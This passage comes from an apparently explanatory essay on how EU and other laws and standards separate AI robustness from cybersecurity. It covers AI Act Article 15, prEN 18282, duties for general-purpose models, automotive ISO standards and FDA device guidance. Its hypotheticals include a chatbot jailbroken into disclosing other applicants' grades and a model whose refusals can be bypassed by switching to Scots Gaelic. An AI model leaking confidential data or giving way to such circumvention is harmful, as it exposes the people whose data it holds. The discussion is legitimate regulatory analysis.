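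The difference in measures is odd, because organisational measures often work well against attacks. An insurer could defeat the pasted mark without changing the model, by accepting X-rays only from hospitals, not claimants. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, includes organisational as well as technical solutions, so it covers more than the paragraph it supports.

Certification matters more in practice. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a system of certificates for digital products and services. If a high-risk AI system has such a certificate, the AI Act presumes that it meets the cybersecurity requirements the certificate covers, but there is no equivalent presumption for robustness.

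"Cybersecurity" also has different meanings in the two laws. Nolte and colleagues point out that the definition in the Cybersecurity Act also covers unintended causes. It refers to cyber threats, which include any event that could damage or disrupt a system, so a flood in a server room would count. Suppose a laboratory shows that a device copes with X-rays corrupted by a faulty cable. That result could support a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act, but the AI Act treats a faulty cable as a matter of robustness, for which the certificate creates no presumption. The manufacturer would have to prove the same thing separately for the AI Act.

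The maximum fine is the same under every label. A provider that breaches either paragraph can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Is a jailbreaker an unauthorised third party?

Suppose a university interviews applicants with a chatbot that can also access their files. An applicant logs in as invited and uses a jailbreak to get other applicants' grades.

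The applicant is a third party, since the university runs the system and another company built it. Whether the applicant is "unauthorised" depends on what the authorisation covers. If it covers access, the applicant is authorised and paragraph 5 doesn't apply. If it covers particular acts, the applicant is unauthorised, because nobody gave them permission to alter the system's outputs. The second reading suits the paragraph better, because altering outputs is the act it prohibits.

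Nolte and colleagues also place jailbreaks under cybersecurity. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports this view. It lists the circumvention of safety measures among the risks that should be considered in cybersecurity protection for the most capable general-purpose models. The point is not settled, though, because a recital can guide interpretation but doesn't create a duty by itself, and this one concerns models rather than high-risk systems.

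The draft standard uses two words that don't cover the same people. Its introduction refers to "unauthorized" third parties, as Article 15 does, while its definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious" ones and cites Recital 76. A person who confuses a drone with a patterned umbrella to escape a stalker is unauthorised but not malicious. An admissions officer who jailbreaks the chatbot out of spite is malicious, but may be authorised and is hardly a third party to the university. According to the introduction, providers should also take foreseeable misuse into account. That is a reason to include jailbreaks by ordinary users, since any chatbot provider can foresee them.

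Even on the narrow reading, the applicant's jailbreak might still fall under Article 15. Paragraph 4 covers errors that arise from a system's interaction with people, and disclosing confidential grades is an error in the ordinary sense. The same paragraph would cover a chatbot whose safeguards weaken during a long conversation with someone in distress.

### General-purpose models

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, such as the university's chatbot. The chatbot's language model falls under a separate chapter on general-purpose AI. Article 55 imposes that chapter's strictest duties on models with *systemic risk*, meaning risks that come from the most capable models and could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

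Providers of these models must test them, including with adversarial methods, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Nolte and colleagues find no equivalent explicit duty for robustness.

The same weakness can create different legal duties depending on whether someone exploits it deliberately. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests in English but often answers them in Scots Gaelic. If a criminal switches to Scots Gaelic to get an answer, the provider's cybersecurity duty arguably applies. But when native speakers get harmful answers without trying to, the provider has an explicit duty to act only if the problem amounts to a systemic risk, and harm to a few hundred people might not qualify.

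A company that builds a high-risk system on the model has a robustness duty under paragraph 4. But it may be unable to retrain the model or see its training data, so the duty can fall on the company least able to fix the fault. That company could still add a filter or switch to another model, and the Act requires the model's provider to give it technical information.

According to the European Parliament timeline, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for it. The Commission instead points providers to a code of practice, which doesn't give them a presumption of compliance.

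### The standards in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as university admissions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason given in the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed them, is that standards were late. The European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one.

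The European Commission asked for robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects, according to its *General FAQ*, and the two standards are now at very different stages. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the cybersecurity draft entered its *enquiry*, the public comment stage, on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. National bodies collected comments over the summer, and the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* page lists Lithuania's enquiry as running from 15 May to 14 July.

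Publication alone would not create a presumption of compliance, because the Commission must first cite the standard in the Official Journal. The text may also change less than commenters hope. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies, adopted exceptional measures to speed up their AI standards. If an enquiry has a positive outcome, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this for prEN 18282, the first edition could keep both the draft's two accounts of who counts as an attacker and its definition of an adversarial example that requires no attacker.

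Robustness is harder to find in the planned standards. In May 2025 the German institute DIN listed "Accuracy and robustness" as Part 2 (prEN 18229-2) of a planned series on trustworthy AI. By July 2026 that number belonged to transparency in a Luxembourg list, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), which had no part on accuracy or robustness. Work began on two new parts on 4 August, and DIN's register lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5.

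Some documents are out of date. One DIN entry still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary about transparency. A robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, lists prEN 18229-2 as the coming reference. A company that followed either could end up with a standard on the wrong subject.

DIN's entry for Part 5 gives a title, a start date and a committee, but no summary. There is no public draft, so it is unclear whether the standard will separate natural disturbances from distribution shift, or how it will treat failures that an attacker could also exploit. The committee is a working group on "foundational and societal aspects", while a different group is writing the cybersecurity standard. Bezombes and colleagues warned about this kind of separation in 2023.

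Time is also short. The quality management standard took about a year to go from enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to enter enquiry by about December 2026 to be cited before the first high-risk duties apply. Otherwise, a provider could have a recognised way to show that its system resists attacks, but would have to work out its own way to show that the system copes with a new hospital. Companies would then have a reason to spend their testing budget on attacks, whichever problem is more common.

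A finished standard may not settle much either. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Commission recognised in its request the need for a range of technical options suited to a system's purpose, but that the planned standards are too general to provide them. Outsiders also have limited ways to follow the work. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

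### Road vehicles

Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to the maker of a driverless taxi, because the Act leaves motor vehicles mostly to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Future rules made under those laws must still take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Car engineers already work with four international documents that divide failures by cause.

**ISO 26262** (2018) covers *functional safety*, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D. At level D, a typical target for random hardware failures is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

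**ISO 21448** (2022) covers the *safety of the intended functionality*. It applies when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as when a working camera can't read a sign against low sun. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such failures and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't yet know about. The standard includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on an assistance system. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

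**ISO/SAE 21434** (2021) covers cybersecurity. Engineers estimate how feasible an attack is, because a failure rate per hour means little for attacks. Using one of the standard's methods, they score the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the system that an attack requires, along with the attacker's window of opportunity. These factors are close to the threat model for the sticker fraudster.

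**ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) adapts the first two standards to AI. It covers malfunctions and insufficient performance in a car's AI components, and extends the safety work to areas such as the choice of training data.

A misread stop sign could start in any of them.

| Cause of the misreading | Where the case starts |
|---|---|
| A short circuit corrupts the camera image | ISO 26262 |
| Thick fog, or a skate shop's sticker | ISO 21448 |
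| An attacker's sticker | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Training photographs that taught the model to rely on hedges | ISO/PAS 8800, together with ISO 21448 |

The standards include several provisions for referring a case from one to another. ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity teams. ISO 21448 has a table that lists the right standard for other kinds of hazard, and ISO/SAE 21434 bases its ratings of physical harm on the severity scale in ISO 26262. The safety and security teams would probably each have to refer an attacker's sticker on a road sign to the other. The security team can rate how likely the attack is, but the sticker exploits a poor sign reader and never touches the car's electronics, so the fix falls to the engineers who deal with ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

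The fraudster who waits for fog shows how a handover from safety to security engineers can fail. A safety engineer finds that the camera misreads a stop sign in dense fog at the bottom of a hill, calculates that taxis rarely meet those conditions, and accepts the risk. A security engineer would rate the same failure as easy to exploit, because the fraudster needs no equipment at the junction, only some patience. But the security engineer will never see the case unless the safety engineer asks whether someone might wait for fog on purpose.

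A driver who straps a weight to the steering wheel, so that a sensor registers hands that aren't there, is deliberately defeating a safeguard. ISO 21448 may exclude this as abuse, and a security team may not think of the car's owner as an attacker, so both may miss the case. This gap resembles the problem of the authorised jailbreaker.

The standards are voluntary, but manufacturers also have related legal duties. Since July 2024 every new car sold in the EU has had to comply with UN Regulation 155, which requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity. Many use ISO/SAE 21434 to help show that they have one. Separate EU rules for fully automated vehicles require evidence on both malfunctions and insufficient performance. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid scrutiny by relabelling a failure, although the label affects which specialists examine it and how they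 calculate the risk.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats distribution shift as a cybersecurity threat when attackers cause it by changing the underlying data to make a model perform worse. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists this as performance drift, alongside data poisoning, model evasion and data leakage. Elsewhere the draft treats drift as an ordinary problem that manufacturers should monitor, because patients, equipment and medical practice change over time. FDA guidance is not binding, even in final form.

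Listing drift in both places makes practical sense because a hospital that sees its pneumonia model getting worse can't know at first whether someone has tampered with the data or a technician has installed a new X-ray machine. The overlap gives the security team a reason to look at falling accuracy, and the monitoring team a reason to consider an attack.

Binding law treats security vulnerabilities and drift less evenly. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer of a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities after sale. The section does not require a similar plan for drift that nobody caused, although general rules on device quality and injury reporting still apply.

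The label can also affect how quickly a manufacturer may release a fix. Under 2017 FDA guidance on a common type of approval, a software change usually needs no new application if it is made solely to strengthen cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. Closing an open network port would qualify. Retraining the pneumonia model to ignore pasted hospital marks probably would not, because it would also change the model's answers for some genuine X-rays. The manufacturer could have described that change to the FDA in advance, in a plan that allows specified updates without a new application. Without such a plan, it may have to show that the retrained model is still safe and effective for ordinary patients, even though an attack prompted the retraining.
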